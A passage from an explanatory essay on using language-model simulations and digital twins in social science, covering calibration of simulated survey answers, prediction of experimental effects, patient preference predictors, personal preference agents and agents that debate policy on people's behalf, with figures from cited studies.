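The tuned estimate is about as precise as a survey of 470 people. If a human answer cost $5 and a simulated one cost a cent, the firm would have spent $104 on simulations to save about $365 on human answers. When the simulated sample is very large, a survey of $n$ people is about as precise as one of $n/(1-\rho^2)$ people without simulations, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and simulated answers. Doubling the equivalent number of people would take a correlation of about 0.7.

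Gains from adding simulated answers to human samples have been small so far. Hullman and colleagues report a study in which 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective size of a human sample from 10,000 to at most 11,275. In another, which used 100 human answers to large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers choose among several corrections and divide a budget between human answers and predictions.

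### What the correction assumes

The firm's estimate of 45.8% depends on these assumptions:

1. The 400 people and the 10,000 simulated residents come from the same population, or the firm knows how to weight them so that they match.
2. The firm uses the same prompt for both groups.
3. The model did not train on the 400 people's answers.
4. The sample is large enough to estimate the error reliably. The method is right on average, but any single sample can mislead.

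Under these assumptions, calibration also removes much of the asker's influence. Suppose the firm says in its prompt that it hopes for strong support, and this raises simulated support by 20 points in both groups. The figures become 80% and 82%, their difference is still −2 points, and the estimate barely changes. The same holds for any of the four routes through which wording can affect the answer, as long as the effect is the same size in both groups.

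But if the firm adds the invented worry about traffic injuries only to the descriptions of the 10,000, and their simulated support rises to 82%, the estimate becomes $45 - 0.39 \times (60 - 82) \approx 53.6\%$. If the firm asks the 400 people a loaded question, no later correction will remove its effect, so publishing their questionnaire is as important as publishing the prompt.

The correction also applies only to the question that people answered. Knowing that the error on Main Street is 15 points doesn't help much in estimating the error on assisted dying. Hullman and colleagues wonder whether the human answers alone would serve researchers just as well once they have surveyed enough people to estimate the error.

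### Predicting what an experiment will find

The best evidence that simulations can predict new results comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans who had seen each experiment's materials, then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict each effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved.

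The 2026 Nature version covers slightly fewer effects and more people. Correlations stayed high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain most of the success. They were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Bickley, an outside researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects around twice their real size. Its predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

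If a message raises support for closing Main Street by 5 points among real people, a simulation with this tendency would show a rise of 10, and 5 of those points would be leakage. The simulation could still rank several messages correctly. So a firm could use it to choose which two of ten messages to test on people, but should not publish the size of the simulated effect.

A high correlation is also easier to achieve for effects than for levels of support, because any error that both messages share cancels out. GPT-4 predicted effects somewhat more accurately among white and Republican samples, whereas digital twins in the Pew Research Center's study had especially large errors for Republicans. The studies used different methods, but both results could be true of the same model, since predicting how a message changes Republicans' support doesn't require knowing their initial level of support.

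In a less encouraging comparison, summarized by Hullman and colleagues, Cui and colleagues tested language models on 156 published experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. For studies of socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

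Suppose a single model had both of the higher rates, and the firm tested 100 messages, 20 of which work. The simulation would give significant results for about 16 of the messages that work and 66 of those that don't. About one in five of the significant results would come from messages that work, the same as if the firm had picked messages at random. Ranking messages by the size of the predicted effect makes better use of the simulation than counting significant results.

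### Getting the groups wrong

*AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the Pew Research Center's study of digital twins, reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

Comparing totals misses these kinds of error, as in the example of drivers and non-drivers. The errors fit the findings of Crainic and colleagues, whose simulated partisan gaps were about twice the real ones, and of the European study in which descriptions determined simulated answers too strongly.

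Correcting the overall figure doesn't correct the figures for each group. To publish a figure for bus passengers, the firm needs real bus passengers in its sample. If 50 of the 400 residents ride the bus, the margin of error on their support is about 14 points, too wide to show whether the simulation has exaggerated their view by 10 points. Small groups are therefore the hardest to check, and also the most tempting to simulate, because surveying them costs so much.

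Accuracy for one person is harder still. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were based on. To find out how much of a twin's accuracy comes from personal data, researchers can also run a twin that has none. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) makes preregistered comparisons between people and their twins, and includes an empty persona of this kind along with twins built from demographics alone, from a summary and from the full record. If, for example, the empty twin matches a person on 70% of questions and the full one on 72%, the record has added only two percentage points.

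### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient loses the ability to make decisions, a prediction of what that individual would choose could determine whether they live. Relatives usually try to choose as the patient would have, but they are often wrong, and many find the task very stressful. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use surveys to predict a patient's choice from demographic traits. In 2024, Brian Earp and others proposed a personalized version, the P4, in which developers would further train a language model on the patient's own data, such as emails, medical records and interviews.

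Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer the critics of that proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They concede that nobody can confirm a prediction for an incapacitated patient. The patient can't be asked, and there may be no record of what they wanted. Patients who die can never comment. Those who recover may give a different answer from the one they would have given before, and some illnesses change people so much that it is unclear whether they are the same person in the relevant sense.

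Earp and colleagues reply that this is true of every method, including asking relatives, so the fair test is to compare the methods. Researchers give healthy people hypothetical medical scenarios and see whether relatives, a demographic model or a P4 best predicts their choices. They can also study people who are close to losing capacity, and compare predictions from earlier data with what those people say shortly before losing it and, if possible, after recovering.

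In early results of this kind, models were about as accurate as relatives. Earp and colleagues cite one prototype that was up to 70.6% accurate. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports accuracies of 70.5% and 69.9% for GPT-4 in two experiments. Accuracy rose from 53% to 64% when the model saw ten of a person's earlier choices instead of five, and then levelled off. On their project page, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the P4's developers report that an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time.

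These tests don't settle how much the asker influences the answers. One critic, Sharadin, points out that politeness and word choice in a prompt can substantially change a model's performance. Two others, Starke and Jox, argue that nobody would rely on a relative who favored or opposed life support depending on how the question was phrased. Earp and colleagues agree that this sensitivity is a problem, and note that people have it too. They suggest testing prompts systematically and letting hospital staff choose only from those that pass.

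An asker-swap test would suit this case because it doesn't require the patient's answer. Suppose a son hopes his mother's treatment will continue and a daughter hopes it will stop. If the prediction depends on which of them typed the question, the doctors should not use it.

### Why not just read what the patient wrote?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 faces a dilemma. If the patient's records contain relevant evidence, such as a conversation about life support, the family and doctors would do better to read it themselves, because training a model on the conversation removes who the patient was talking to, when, and whether she was joking. If the records contain no such evidence, the model still produces an answer based on patterns in the wider population. For example, it might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror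 films tend to refuse life support. That answer would be no more personal than a demographic prediction, but it would look personal and might even sound like the patient.

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date, source and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose a treatment. The family and doctors would then decide.

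The dilemma is weak because evidence comes in degrees. A patient may have left no statement about ventilators but have refused one operation, complained about a friend's last months in hospital, and worried about being a burden. A model might weigh such scattered clues better than an exhausted relative could. To find out, researchers would have to report accuracy separately for people whose records nearly state the answer and people whose records barely touch on it, because an average mixes the two groups.

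The asker can also influence what the retriever returns. A search for "signs that she would refuse a ventilator" may return different statements from a search for "signs that she would accept one". But the daughter can read each statement and argue about what her mother meant, which she can't do with a percentage.

The two designs become more alike if the P4 has to cite its evidence. Earp and colleagues imagine one that points to a dated email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. Hullman and colleagues caution that the reasons a model gives often leave out what affected its prediction, so the family should treat its explanation as a guess, even though the email itself is evidence.

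Another suggestion, from Ballantyne and Style and taken up by Earp and colleagues, is that the model could draft a person's advance directive while that person is still healthy. The person could approve or edit each prediction, so someone who knows the answer would check it before the directive is needed.

### What approval by the represented person proves

A home energy experiment shows how such a check can go wrong. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build each of them an agent that would answer as they would. A language model wrote a first description of each person from a background survey. In an interview, each participant corrected the description, answered three test scenarios and then saw the agent's answers. Where the two sets of answers differed significantly, Fell used the participant's comments to update the description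 and repeated the test. Later, participants and agents separately answered a new set of scenarios.

Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but on the new scenarios, agreement between people and their agents ranged from nearly complete to nearly absent. People sometimes chose "neither", but the agents never did, and the agents gave "strong" answers more often. On a proposal to slow electric car charging when little renewable power was available, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favor. The agents did best where people agreed with one another, and a personal description matters least in those cases.

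Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. Participants saw only a few tests, and most of these went well because Fell had adjusted the agent until they did. People tend to find general statements accurate when they believe the statements are about them, as with horoscopes. Participants may also have wanted the agent to succeed because they had helped to build it.

Some participants also moved their views closer to their agents' answers. One thought that cheaper energy for poorer households should depend on the time of use, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer stressed how hard it can be for such households to shift their use, and after reading it, the participant felt that it had captured everything they wanted. The participant's thinking may have genuinely improved, or they may have wanted to look kinder. Either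 way, the agent's answer had helped create the opinion that was then used to confirm it.

The study is small and used one model. Fell also notes that people's own answers on an unfamiliar subject shift from week to week, so the later survey is an imperfect standard. Still, each participant saw only one agent, so none could have noticed that the agents all leaned the same way.

Approval would be more informative if the designer recorded people's answers before showing them the agent's, and scored the agent against their answers. For an advance directive, patients would write down their own choice before the model suggests one. The designer could also show some participants an answer from somebody else's agent and say it came from their own. If 80% approve of their own agent's answer and 70% approve of a stranger's, most of the approval does not depend on whether the agent represents them.

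### Agents that speak for people in a discussion

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that represent people in policy debates. In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In one, they themselves debated with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then debated on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

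Participants rated debating for themselves 7.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, having an agent debate for them 6.9, and the single AI 6.1. In this direct comparison, the agents closed 0.8 of the 1.5 points between the single AI and debating in person, or a little over half. The researchers also report that the agents closed 68% of the gap on a separate satisfaction questionnaire.

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately. Given Fell's results, this is weak evidence that the agents argued as the participants would have. Participants' preferred budgets also changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent debated for them, and by 15.4 when they did the debating. So an agent that faithfully defended the opinion a participant gave in the interview would have been defending one the participant had partly abandoned by the end.

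The agents' influence also depended on how their instructions were written. In 5,947 debates between agents representing simulated people, the final budget was closer to a person's own preference if that person's agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative, named specific numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on the other four models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less. Two people with the same opinion could get different results because one wrote a pushier prompt. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about the risk of someone manipulating the system in this way.

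An earlier stage of the project shows why approval can't come from simulated people. Anthis and colleagues first had agents draft policies and asked simulated people whether they were satisfied. The simulated people said yes so readily that every debate ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then switched the task to dividing a budget because it forces people to disagree.

### People nobody can ask

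Each of these checks needs answers from real people. Hullman and colleagues review proposals to simulate people from the past, attitudes in the future, and experiments too harmful to run. These proposals all rely on a simulation that researchers validated on different people.

Absent people are the easiest of these cases, because a researcher can usually reach some of them. If the firm wants the views of residents who have moved away, it can find 50 of them and use their answers to correct the simulation, assuming that those 50 resemble the rest. The dead have left letters, diaries and votes. A researcher can hold some of these back and test whether a simulation predicts them, provided they weren't in the model's training data. Success would support the simulation on subjects the person wrote about, but not on later ones such as gene editing.

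People who are not yet born have left no answers to compare with a simulation. The closest test would be to ask a model trained only on texts from before, say, 1950 to predict opinion in the 1980s, then compare its predictions with surveys from that decade. That would show how well the method predicted one past change, but change over the next 30 years could be quite different.

Reflective verdicts have the same gap. The correction formula needs $\bar Y$, the real answers to the question under study, but the simulated hog farmer's month of reflection has no real counterpart. Suppose 70% of simulated farmers support a ban on crates after the charity's readings, while 30% of real farmers support one today. Correcting the simulation with today's answers gives 30% again, which removes the change that reflection was supposed to produce. Leaving it uncorrected gives 70%, and nobody can tell how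 much of the increase reflects the farmers' own views and how much the charity's influence. A deliberative poll of real farmers could supply a $\bar Y$ for what people think after a weekend of study, but not after a year.

Earp and colleagues can defend an imperfect prediction for an unconscious patient because somebody has to decide about the ventilator today, and relatives often guess the patient's wishes wrong. The charity has no such deadline and can phone the farmers to ask what they think.
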